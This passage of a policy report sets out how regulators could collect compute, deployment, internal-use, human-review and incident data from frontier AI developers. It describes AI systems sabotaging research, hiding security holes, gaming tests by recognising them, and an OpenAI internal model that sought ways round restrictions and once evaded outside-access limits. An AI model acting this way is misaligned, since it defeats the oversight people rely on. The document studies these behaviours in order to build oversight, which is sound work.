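
Leaving out the writing puts the run back under the threshold at 40% utilisation, though only by about 0.1%.

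Erben and colleagues would count all computation that contributes directly to changes in the deployed model's parameters. The attempts would probably count, because they depend on the model in training. Computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, would not, because a developer can reuse that data elsewhere. The Commission's guidelines do count it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Developers that did identical work could therefore report different totals under different rules.

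Erben and colleagues would also exclude experiments and abandoned runs. A developer that stopped a run at 9×10^25 FLOP and started again from scratch would leave the first attempt out of the finished model's total. The supervisor would learn of that attempt only from a form covering all of the developer's compute.

### Where the rest of the compute goes

Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or inference, according to media reports cited in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Figures on final training runs alone would have covered only a small part of the company's research.

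Chan and colleagues propose a metric called "distribution of compute usage", which is how much FLOP a company uses for each activity, from pretraining and experiments to internal inference and service to customers. They are especially interested in internal inference, such as running coding agents for the company's own researchers. Internal and customer use both tend to rise as a company grows, but internal use should rise faster if AI systems are taking over the company's research.

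Suppose customers account for 50 million chip-hours in one quarter and internal use for 5 million. A year later, the figures are 100 million and 40 million, so internal use has risen from 10% of customer use to 40%. An analyst would have good reason to ask what the internal agents are doing and who checks their work. But the ratio would also rise if customers moved to a rival, or if a more efficient model needed less compute to serve them.

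Their other metric, "capital share of AI R&D spending", is about money:

capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

Total spending includes labour, compute and all other costs. A company that spends $6 billion on compute for research, $2 billion on staff and $1 billion on other costs has a capital share of 67%. If it spends $9 billion on compute the next year and the other costs stay the same, the share rises to 75%. The company may have bought inference for AI agents that do work its staff used to do, paid for a bigger training run, or paid 50% more for the same amount of compute. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the capital share together with the distribution of compute, which would help separate extra inference from extra training.

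The capital share is easier to collect than the distribution, since companies already record research spending for tax and budgeting. To report the distribution, a developer would have to label its computing jobs, perhaps with software that classifies each job as it reaches the cluster. Developers will define the categories differently. For example, an agent that runs experiments might count as internal inference at one company and as experimentation at another. Until a supervisor standardizes the definitions, it can track one company over time more reliably than it can compare companies.

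Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of compute as highly sensitive, because rivals could use it to learn how large and productive a developer's research is. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but would be poorly suited to supervision, because they could hide a sharp change at one company.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes confidential quarterly filings based on the share of compute that goes to autonomous work in each category of research. Developers' estimates, such as the hours of human research that AI systems replaced, would only supplement this measure. An auditor can check the compute share against job records, but has much less evidence for checking an estimate of hours.

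### Compute as a sign of risk

These figures help to spot danger only if compute is related to it, and there is evidence that it is. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which larger training runs generally produced models that predicted text better. But compute predicts a model's average performance over many tests better than its ability at a single task, which is what a supervisor worried about cyberattacks needs to know.

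Developers also need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. If the amount halved every year, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 FLOP with 2.5×10^25 two years later. One estimate in the forum discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* puts the pretraining of DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, two Chinese models from 2025, at about 3×10^24 FLOP each, which is 100 to 200 times less than its figure for GPT-4.5. The DeepSeek figure can be reproduced by multiplying 6 × 3.7×10^10 active parameters × 1.5×10^13 tokens, which gives 3.3×10^24. A regulator could lower its threshold in response, but the lower threshold would also cover many older and weaker models.

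Distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", makes the count harder to interpret. Suppose the teacher is the example model and the student has 4×10^10 parameters. Training the student on 10^13 tokens takes 2.4×10^24 FLOP, and running the teacher over the same tokens takes another 8×10^24. Erben and colleagues would count the teacher's inference but not the 9.6×10^25 FLOP used to train it. The student's total would therefore be 1.04×10^25 FLOP, about a tenth of the American threshold, even though the student may have learned much of what the teacher can do.

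A developer can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer. The example model uses about 8×10^11 FLOP per token. A direct answer of 500 tokens takes 4×10^14 FLOP, and 50,000 tokens of reasoning take 100 times as much, but the model's training total stays the same. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argues that such methods undermine laws based on the scale of pretraining. He expects more companies to reach the frontier if they no longer need the largest training runs, and he thinks regulators should also monitor inference compute, data and new algorithms.

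Caputo wrote in January 2025, amid reports that larger pretraining runs were giving disappointing results. Later that year OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-5, which likely reversed the usual trend by using less compute in its final training run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If OpenAI had kept making each generation about 100 times larger than the last, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

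Epoch AI attributes the drop to better use of reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for later training. New methods for training models to reason, which appeared around September 2024, let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training with the new methods achieves the same performance as spending $200 million and $2 million without them. These figures are rough and vary with the test.

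A supervisor who tracked only the size of final training runs would have seen it fall while the models improved. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's annual spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion over the same period, so a reporting form that included experiments would have shown the growth.

GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4's training compute at 2×10^25 FLOP. On those figures, most of the best models used less than 6×10^25 FLOP, which would have been below the American threshold.

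Epoch AI expected the slowdown to end and "GPT-6" to take more compute than GPT-4.5. Its estimates date from September 2025, so they don't cover GPT-6 Astra or any other model released in 2026. Testing the forecast would require data from OpenAI, but Chan and colleagues note that many frontier companies stopped disclosing pretraining compute in 2024.

Defenders of compute reply that no other indicator is available so early. A developer can estimate the size of a training run while planning it, but a supervisor can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable criterion for now, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

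Compute is also hard to hide at the largest scale. Belfield points out that only one to three companies worldwide can do many of the steps in making advanced AI chips, while each item on the nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He estimates that a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP, which he thinks possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of H100-class chips and about 5 gigawatts of power. A supervisor could compare a developer's figures with the records of chip makers and cloud companies. Belfield accepts that his case depends on compute continuing to drive progress, and that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken it.

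His argument works well for huge pretraining runs but badly for methods that use less compute. Erben and colleagues would use a compute threshold to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, rather than to track a fixed level of ability, and the evidence supports about that much. Supervisors have good reason to look more closely at a developer that uses a lot of compute, but they should not be reassured when a developer uses little. At 40% utilisation, the distillation example, including the teacher's inference, would need about 3,400 of the 30,000 chips for 90 days, and the 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning would need about 3,250. A company with 100,000 chips could do both with about 7% of its capacity, and an analyst would struggle to distinguish that change from the ordinary quarterly variation in experiments.

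## Deployment data: public release and use inside the company

A supervisor with only compute figures could not tell Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 from its Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Only members of Anthropic's trusted access programmes can use Mythos 5.1, and its safeguards allow work in those fields, according to Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

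The safeguards sit outside the model's weights. Nachez, in *Same model, different safeguards*, reports that Anthropic described those on the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as a layer of configuration that it applies when the model runs. A company that works this way can change what its users can do without new training. OpenAI has also divided access to a single model, GPT-6 Astra, by limiting its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

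### The deployment as the unit

Developers should therefore report on deployments. A deployment is a particular model with particular safeguards, tools and permissions, in the hands of particular users. Suppose a developer has trained one model, X, and uses it in four ways:

| Deployment | Safeguards | Tools and permissions | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat service | All filters on | Web search | General public |
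| Coding agent | All filters on | Runs programs and contacts any website | Business customers |
| Security service | Cyber filters off | Runs programs on a closed network | 60 vetted security firms |
| Research agent | No filters | Edits the developer's training code | 300 of the developer's own staff |

If the developer only had to list its models, it would list X once. The supervisor would learn that X is on the market, but not that 300 people have an unfiltered version that can alter the code for the next model.

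The form needs a rule for what counts as a separate deployment. Thousands of business customers may each connect the coding agent to their own systems, and a row for each would be too many for an analyst to review. The supervisor could group customers by the most powerful permission their agent has, with one row for all customers whose agent can make payments and another for those whose agent can only read files. It could then ask for a new row whenever the model, safeguards, tools, permissions or class of users changes.

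Developers also cannot see everything that happens to their models after release. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, traces this information along a chain. Hosts such as cloud companies make a model available, application providers build products on it, people and organisations use those products, and other people are affected. A developer at the top of this chain can count the requests its model receives from a recruitment company's software, but may not know that the software rejects job applicants.

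### Public release

Stein and Dunlop divide what a regulator could learn after release into who uses a model, how they use it, and what harm results. Harm belongs with incident data. For the other two, a supervisor could ask for six kinds of figures on each public deployment:

| Field | What a change could mean | A harmless explanation | What the figure could give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage volume, by sector and country | A critical industry has come to depend on the model | The developer cut its prices | Market share and large customers |
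| Access tiers: organisations and people in each | More people can reach a version with fewer safeguards | The developer admitted more hospitals to a programme for defending their networks | Which organisations are worried about attacks |
| Tool and network permissions | Agents can do more damage when something goes wrong | A new feature reads web pages but cannot post to them | Product plans |
| Safeguard changes | The developer loosened a filter to please customers | Staff fixed a filter that stopped harmless questions | Weak points that an attacker could use |
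| Blocked requests, by subject | More people are attempting misuse, or a filter has weakened | The developer adjusted the filter | How sensitive the filter is |
| Account bans, by reason | An organised group is abusing the service | One spammer opened thousands of accounts | The identity of a banned user, if the category is small |

Usage volume is the denominator for most of the other figures, and it is somewhat useful on its own. Stein and Dunlop would break it down by sector, location and application so that regulators could, for example, give more scrutiny to models that critical industries rely on. Suppose water companies' use of an agent grows from 2,000 to 90,000 hours in a quarter while total use grows by 20%. The figures wouldn't show whether the agent was running pumps or answering customers' letters, so the analyst would have to ask.

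Companies will object that such figures expose their business, but governments already collect comparable data. Stein and Dunlop point out that Britain's Office for National Statistics continuously receives anonymised payment data from credit card providers and publishes it for economic research.

For each access tier, the supervisor needs to know how many people have access as well as how many organisations. If a developer expands its restricted programme from 40 organisations to 50, and one of the new ones is a large contractor that gives access to all its engineers, the number of people could go from 400 to 6,000. The supervisor can track both counts without learning any names, which removes most of the objection that reporting would reveal customers' secrets.

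Permissions matter because tools change what a model can do. Stein and Dunlop note that a system's performance may change when someone connects it to a tool such as a web browser, so tests before release may not describe the product people use. The form should separate permission to read from permission to act, because an agent that reads a bank's website can be misled by what it finds, but one that can also submit forms there can move money. A developer could report the share of agent-hours at each permission level, which would reveal far less than a list of the tools in each product.

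Developers should record safeguard changes in a dated log. If a developer turned off a filter on 10 April and restored it on 24 May, a form describing the safeguards on the last day of each quarter would look the same on 31 March and 30 June, even though the filter had been off for 44 days. Each log entry would give the date, the deployment, whether the change made the safeguard stricter or looser, and the reason. This is among the most useful fields and also among the most dangerous to leak, because a thief with a current copy would know where to attack. The developer could leave the filter's technical details out of the log and keep them for an examiner.

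### Reading blocked requests and bans

Blocked requests may indicate attempted misuse, but their number depends on what the developer counts as a block. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 hands certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Suppose a similar service receives a billion requests in a quarter, refuses 10,000 and hands over 290,000. Its block rate is 10 per million if it counts only refusals and 300 per million if it also counts handovers, so a supervisor would need the two reported separately.

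Filters also stop harmless requests, which can outnumber the dangerous ones they stop. Suppose that 100 in every million requests are dangerous and the filter stops 90 of them, but it also stops one harmless request in every thousand. It then blocks about 1,090 requests per million, about 1,000 of them harmless. If dangerous requests double, the total rises by 8% to about 1,180, an increase that an analyst could easily put down to chance.

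Now suppose that in the same quarter the developer halves the rate at which the filter stops harmless requests. The total falls to about 680 per million, so the supervisor would see blocked requests drop by 38% even though attempts at misuse had doubled.

The analyst would see from the log of safeguard changes that the two quarters are not comparable. A developer could also run the same dangerous and harmless test requests through its filter every quarter and report how many of each the filter stopped. If it still stopped 90 of 100 dangerous ones, the analyst could rule out a general weakening of the filter. The test set would become less useful as attackers found new wording, so the developer would have to add requests while keeping the old ones for comparison.

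Ban counts have a similar flaw because they depend on how hard the company looks for misuse. Stein and Dunlop mention that some application providers scan conversations to find and close the accounts of state-backed hackers. If one of those providers halved its investigations team, its bans would probably fall, which would look like a drop in misuse. It would help to know how the company found each group of accounts and how many accounts it believes belonged to the same person or organisation.

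### Users' privacy

None of these counts requires a supervisor to read anyone's conversations, and that limit is worth keeping. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats with AI limits political freedom, especially where politics is becoming more authoritarian. They compare the extreme case to proposals for scanning WhatsApp messages on users' phones. They also mention arguments for monitoring usage only by businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries.

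That would be a sensible cutoff for detailed figures. A business that runs agents in a power station has a weaker claim to privacy than someone who asks a chatbot about an illness, and its agents can do more harm. For consumer services, national totals would be enough for most purposes.

Totals can still identify people when the numbers are small. If a form showed that one account in a small country was banned for questions about a particular poison, officials there might work out whose it was. The usual remedy is to merge any category with fewer than, say, ten accounts into a larger one. But merging would hide the rare and serious cases that a supervisor most wants to know about, so a developer would have to report those separately, as events.

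### Use inside the company

Staff at a frontier developer often work with a model weeks or months before the public does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. Staff may also have "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product. The models they use may have access to training systems, security controls and the weights.

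Quarterly reports alone can miss much of this period. If a developer began using a model on 2 April and released it six weeks later, the supervisor would first see it in the filing for the quarter ending 30 June. By then the public would have had the model for more than six weeks.

Researchers have often defined internal deployment as use only by the organisation that developed the model. Under that definition, a model that edits a company's training code would no longer appear on the form once the company released it to the public, although the editing would be just as risky as before. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an internally deployed model as one that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, testing models or maintaining the company's core systems. This definition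 suits a form organised by deployment, because the public version and the research version of a model get separate rows.

Charnock and colleagues sort what developers should disclose into four categories:

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Why a developer might object |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on public tests of AI research skills; how the models' abilities differ from those of public ones | Rivals could learn about a new model early and speed up their own work |
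| Usage | Kinds of task; whether agents run for minutes, hours or days without a human steering them; share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews | Rivals could learn how the company works, and light oversight would look bad |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring systems; results of attempts to fool them; scores on tests for misaligned behaviour | Attackers, or a misaligned model, could learn where the safeguards are weak |
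| Governance | Prohibited uses; number and seniority of staff with access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | The findings could damage the company's reputation |

Their general answer to the objections is to publish summaries and send the details privately to regulators or trusted evaluators. For capabilities, they suggest telling regulators immediately how an internal model relates to the public ones, and telling the public after a short delay.

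Confidential filing works well for keeping a company's data from rivals and attackers. It protects the company less from embarrassment, as Charnock and colleagues admit, because the regulator itself may find the company's practices alarming. They also note that if a company must disclose what it learns about its own governance, it may choose not to look too closely. A supervisor could reduce that temptation by asking every company for the same facts, so that none gains from not knowing them.

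If companies will not answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would start with four. What worrying behaviour does the company monitor for, and how will it respond? How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public models? What safety mitigations are in place? What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and by what method?

Only the last question has a numerical answer. The others would produce useful prose, but a supervisor could not chart it from quarter to quarter. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how many internal deployments are active at once and how long each has been running, but gave these questions lower priority. For routine data, both should rank near the top. The answers take little effort to report and reveal little to a rival, and without them the supervisor cannot tell whether answers to the other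 questions cover everything the company is doing.

Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days or whenever a developer's use of internal models changes significantly, whichever comes first. They concede that "significant" still needs a definition. One option, which they take from Delaney and colleagues, is to require an update when something undermines the company's last safety case, its argument that the model is safe to use in a given setting. Like any event report, this update would depend on the developer, who would have to notice that its own argument had failed.

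### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues organise their guide around how harm could come about. An AI system could act on its own or an employee could misuse one, and for each threat they ask about means, motive and opportunity. For an AI system, means covers how well it does research and writes software. Motive covers logs of past misbehaviour and tests in which staff offer the model a tempting chance to break a rule. Opportunity covers its permissions and who monitors it. For an employee, the corresponding evidence includes how much more harm the internal model would enable than a public one, security vetting, and the number of people at each level of access.

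Evidence on opportunity is the easiest for a supervisor to collect routinely, because companies already have access counts and permissions in their systems. Evidence on motive is much harder to use, because a model may behave well in a test designed to tempt it if it recognises the test. A falling rate of misbehaviour could therefore mean that the model is more honest, or that it is better at recognising tests.

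Delaney and colleagues would send most of the evidence on employees to regulators in a confidential annex, because it could guide a malicious insider. They would publish summaries on AI misbehaviour more freely. They also say developers can generally limit their reports to the most capable or highest-risk internal model. That saves work, but the developer would usually decide which model was riskiest. If developers filed a short entry for every internal deployment and a full report only on the riskiest, the supervisor could question that choice.

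### Measuring human review

Chan and colleagues propose several metrics that would show how much AI systems do inside a company and how closely people check them. They rate each for feasibility, meaning how easily a company could collect it, and for sensitivity, meaning how much harm disclosure could do. Four of them bear directly on human oversight:

| Metric | How a company would collect it | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
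|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Survey of researchers | Low to moderate | High |
| Researchers' time | Software that classifies what staff do on screen | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Tracking samples of work before and after use | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Permission lists | Record of what AI systems may do, and with whose approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

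High-stakes decisions include launching a training run, dividing compute between teams and deploying a model. For each decision, researchers would report whether an AI system had proposed the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. A company could add these questions to the form that managers already sign before a big training run.

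Chan and colleagues list this metric among the most feasible starting points for tracking oversight, but their detailed assessment rates its feasibility only low to moderate, because a company would first have to define a high-stakes decision. The numbers would also be small. If managers made 12 such decisions in a quarter and adopted an AI system's recommendation in three, the rate would be 25%. If they adopted it in five of 12 the next quarter, the rate would rise to 42%, but a difference of two decisions is weak evidence of a trend. The supervisor would learn more from reading the individual answers, which need the strongest protection of the four because they reveal the company's strategy.

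Data on how researchers spend their time would show whether they are moving from writing code to directing and checking AI systems that write it. The privacy concern here is for employees, who may dislike software that watches their screens. Chan and colleagues propose reporting only the median and mean share of time for each activity across all researchers, which is all the supervisor would need. A rise in checking time could mean that the company has tightened its oversight, that its agents are making more mistakes, or that managers have moved people between projects.

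The third metric comes closest to what a supervisor wants to know, which is how often a mistake gets past the people who are supposed to catch it. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 changes to its code in a quarter, and humans review 4,000 of them:

| | Reviewed by a human | Not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Defects that reviewers caught | 200 | 0 |
| Defects that staff found after the code was in use | 20 | 180 |
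| All known defects | 5.5% | 3% |
| Defects that escaped into use | 0.5% | 3% |

Reviewed code looks worse if the analyst counts all known defects, partly because reviewers find faults that nobody notices in unreviewed code. Staff may also send the riskiest changes for review. The last row is the most important one to monitor.

If the agents double their output the next quarter and humans again review 4,000 changes, the review rate falls from 40% to 20%. At the same escape rates, 500 defects get into use instead of 200, even though the reviewers work as much and as well as before. The rate could also fall for a harmless reason, such as a batch of trivial changes that nobody needed to check.

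The most recent quarter will usually look too good, because staff have had less time to find its defects. Chan and colleagues therefore propose that companies report how long each defect took to find. They also warn that companies may define defects and reviews differently, so a quick glance at one company could count the same as a detailed audit at another. Reviewers may also be worse at spotting mistakes made by AI systems than those made by people. Companies have good reason to want the figures kept confidential, since they could expose poor oversight and raise safety concerns, but that doesn't justify withholding them from a supervisor.

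Permission lists are the easiest of the four to collect, since a company that gives agents access to its systems must already have decided what they may do. An analyst could compare one quarter's list with the last and ask about any action that no longer needs human approval, such as starting a very small training run. But a list records only the rules. Chan and colleagues point out that staff may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. Detailed lists could also help an attacker. A routine filing would need only a few broad statements, such as whether any agent can change production code without human approval.

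### Quarterly and material-change filings

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) propose that governments consider requiring standard reports on matters that current rules cover poorly, such as how a company decides to widen an internal deployment and how it oversees the systems involved. The paper's co-authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

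The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation applies this idea through two filings on the automation of AI research. Developers would submit one every quarter and the other within four business days of discovering a material change. The second filing would also describe any steps in the developer's safety framework that the change had triggered.

The statute would fix four broad categories of disclosure and leave subcategories and measurement rules to the regulator. That should help keep the scheme workable as companies change how they build AI. But the blueprint names only one of the four categories (safety, evaluation and oversight), so it is hard to judge how much work the filings would involve.

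Besides the share of compute that goes to autonomous work, the developer would report the proportion of autonomous outputs that a human examined. Alongside that proportion, it would have to report on whether its oversight is meaningful, according to conditions that include the following:

- People can intervene, and do, before an AI system's output goes into wider use.
- The volume and speed of the output leave a supervisor able to assess each action properly.
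- The supervisor has the information and resources to verify that the system is safe.
- The review procedure keeps people in material control of the system's autonomous decisions.

The second condition guards against a company raising its review rate by rushing reviews. Suppose the company with 20,000 changes a quarter has the same staff review 12,000 of them instead of 4,000, which raises the rate from 20% to 60%. If the staff still spend 2,000 hours in total, the average review drops from 30 minutes to 10. Better tools or shorter changes might explain the drop, but an analyst with the time figures that Chan and colleagues propose would at least know to ask the company about it.

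The blueprint does not say how large a change has to be to count as material. Suppose the regulator set the threshold at a change of ten percentage points in the share of autonomous compute since the last filing. A company that went from 20% to 29% in one quarter and 38% in the next would never have to file early, but its quarterly reports would show the increase. A company that jumped from 20% to 45% in a week would have to report the change within days of discovering it. The regulator would need both kinds of filing to learn of both changes soon enough.

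Americans for Responsible Innovation would protect trade secrets by exempting the filings from freedom of information requests and holding them under security controls that match their sensitivity. The supervisor would receive figures, while the developer would keep the underlying records and with them most of its secrets. The government or an accredited private examiner could inspect those records if a filing raised questions. Companies would be penalized for knowingly false statements, but not for errors they found and corrected in good faith.

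These filings would cover only the automation of AI research. A developer that gave ten times as many outside organisations access to a less restricted model, or let its public agents contact any website, would not have to report the change in these filings. The blueprint also requires developers to publish regular risk reports, but it does not specify fields for public use like those above. A supervisor who wanted data on both public and internal use would have to add those fields.

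### OpenAI's restricted internal model

Data on internal use would have to capture cases like a recent one at OpenAI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew and then restored an internal model that can work by itself for very long periods. During limited and monitored use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. Earlier models tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. Sometimes its steps looked acceptable individually but not as a sequence.

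OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It trained the model further, partly to remember instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions rather than single actions and can pause them. It also made the model's actions easier for users to inspect. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier problem cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

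A form that covered only public models would have shown none of this. A form that described each internal deployment on the last day of the quarter might also have missed the pause, if access had stopped and resumed between two filings. A list of the model's permissions would have been misleading, because in one evaluation the model got past restrictions meant to block outside access. To follow the episode, a supervisor would need the dates when access was paused and restored, the number of staff with access before and after, and a description of the new safeguards. OpenAI published the description, but not the dates or the numbers.

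The blueprint's material-change filings cover changes in how much of its research a company has automated, so the pause might not have triggered one if the model did little of OpenAI's research. Charnock and colleagues would require a report on any significant change in the use of internal models, which fits this case much better. Confidentiality would not have been a major obstacle, since OpenAI voluntarily disclosed both the failures and the remedies to the public.

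Later filings could also include the number of sessions the new monitor pauses. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less, so this number could fall even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. Replaying the same problem cases every quarter would help show whether a drop came from a better model or a more lenient monitor. OpenAI cautions that a replay does not always reproduce the original misbehaviour, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction, so the company would have to run each case many times and report both how often the model misbehaved and how often the monitor caught it.

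## Incident data: what to count and how to read the counts

When a monitor pauses an agent's session, the developer has to decide whether to record an incident. Two companies that define incidents differently will report different numbers for the same behaviour, so a supervisor has to settle its definitions before it can compare their counts.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), separates incidents from hazards. In an AI incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard could plausibly lead to such harm. Near misses are therefore hazards, and so, arguably, are flaws that nobody has triggered yet.

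Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" more broadly than the OECD does, to include events that could have caused harm as well as events that did. A company with two harmful events and 30 near misses would report two incidents under the OECD's definition and 32 under Wei and Heim's.

A supervisor of frontier developers would need somewhat finer terms:

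| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | People, property, rights or the environment suffer damage | An agent deletes a hospital's appointment records |
| Loss of control | An AI system does something that its developer or user did not authorise, and nobody stops it in time | An agent that staff asked to look up statistics breaks into the website that holds them |
| Security breach | A person or an AI system gets into computers or data without permission | A thief copies a model's weights |
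| Misuse | A person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm | A fraudster has an agent send thousands of false invoices |
| Near miss | An event could have caused harm but did not | An agent tries to delete a customer database, and a reviewer rejects the command |

These terms overlap. Harm and near miss describe how an event turned out, while the other three describe what kind of event it was. An agent that breaks into another company's computers causes both a loss of control and a security breach. If the form allowed only one answer, one developer might file the case under security and another under control. A better form would let developers tick every type that applies and report the outcome separately. The analyst would then have to count events rather than ticks, because 40 events could produce 55 ticks.

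### What a record should contain

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's reporting form. The form has 29 criteria, chosen from 88 candidates in four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

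The form makes the date of the event optional and has no field for when or how someone discovered the incident. That makes sense for a form open to the public, who may not know these details. Developers usually know them, and Perset and colleagues say that other reporting schemes may make more of the criteria mandatory.

Chan and colleagues designed a record for developers themselves. Their metric "AI subversion incidents" covers real cases in which an AI system tried to undermine the company's research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, hiding a security hole in code or manipulating test results. Failed attempts count too. They list the metric among the promising candidates for confidential reporting to governments. Neither scheme has all the fields that a supervisor would need:

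| Field | OECD form | Subversion metric | Use to a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of event | Optional | Yes | Puts the event in the right quarter |
| Time of discovery | No | No | Gives the time for which a problem went unnoticed |
| Time of report, and of notice to anyone affected | No | No | Reveals delays after discovery |
| Deployment | Optional | Yes | Links the event to a model, its permissions and its hours of use |
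| Severity | Mandatory | Yes | Separates trivial events from grave ones |
| How the company detected it | No | Yes | Helps explain a change in the count |
| Cause | In part | Yes | Groups events that share a fault |
| Correction | Optional | No | Lets an analyst check whether a fault has returned |

Incident reports should have separate entries for actual and potential damage. The OECD form's severity scale runs from hazard through serious hazard, incident and serious incident to disaster. Chan and colleagues would also record the damage a failed attempt could have done. If a reviewer stops an agent from deleting a database and its backups, there is no actual damage, but the potential damage is severe.

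The entry for cause will often be provisional. Chan and colleagues want companies to judge whether the system was pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions, but they warn that models can produce misleading explanations of their own behaviour. The developer should be able to revise the entry while keeping the original.

In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) propose standard contents for mandatory reports, which would also guide reports from volunteers and the public. Shared fields would help a supervisor match an outside complaint to the developer's record of the same event.

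### Why more reports can mean fewer events

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = true events × share detected × share of detected events reported

Suppose a company reports every event it detects. In one year its agents cause 100 events and its monitors catch 30% of them, so it files 30 reports. The next year it improves both its models and its monitors. Events fall by 30% to 70, but the monitors now catch 60% of them, so the company files 42 reports, 40% more than the year before.

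Conversely, a company that neglects its monitoring can report fewer incidents even as more occur. If events rose from 100 to 140 while detection fell from 30% to 15%, reports would drop from 30 to 21. An analyst who ranked companies by their counts would send examiners to the company that had improved and not to the one that had neglected its monitoring.

The supervisor therefore needs an estimate of the detection rate. Chan and colleagues describe a suitable test, in which staff instruct an AI system to sabotage work in a realistic copy of the company's research environment and then count how many attempts the oversight systems catch. If they catch 60 out of 100, the analyst can divide 42 reports by 0.6 to recover the total of 70 events.

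That estimate assumes the monitors catch real attempts as often as staged ones, but a model told to misbehave may do so more clumsily than one that misbehaves unprompted. If the monitors catch 60% of the staged attempts but only 40% of the real ones, 42 reports mean 105 events, and the year has been slightly worse than the one before. I don't expect this test to give a supervisor a precise correction, but it could show whether detection had changed a lot.

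The entry for how the company detected each event is a useful check on its monitoring. If most reports come from outsiders or from staff who found a problem by chance, the monitors are probably missing many incidents.

### Rates, and what a count of zero means

To calculate an incident rate, an analyst must divide incidents by agent-hours from the same kind of work. Ten incidents in a million hours of security testing is a rate of 10 per million. If the company added 99 million hours of customer service to the denominator, the rate would fall to 0.1 per million and the problem would be hard to see on the form.

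Zero incidents do not mean zero risk. If each trial has a probability p of producing an event, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without an event, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. That still allows up to 10,000 events in a million sessions. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million trials without an event.

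The bound also assumes that the developer's monitors would catch every event. If they catch only 30%, the bound on the true rate is 3/(0.3 × n), or about 3.3% after 300 trials.

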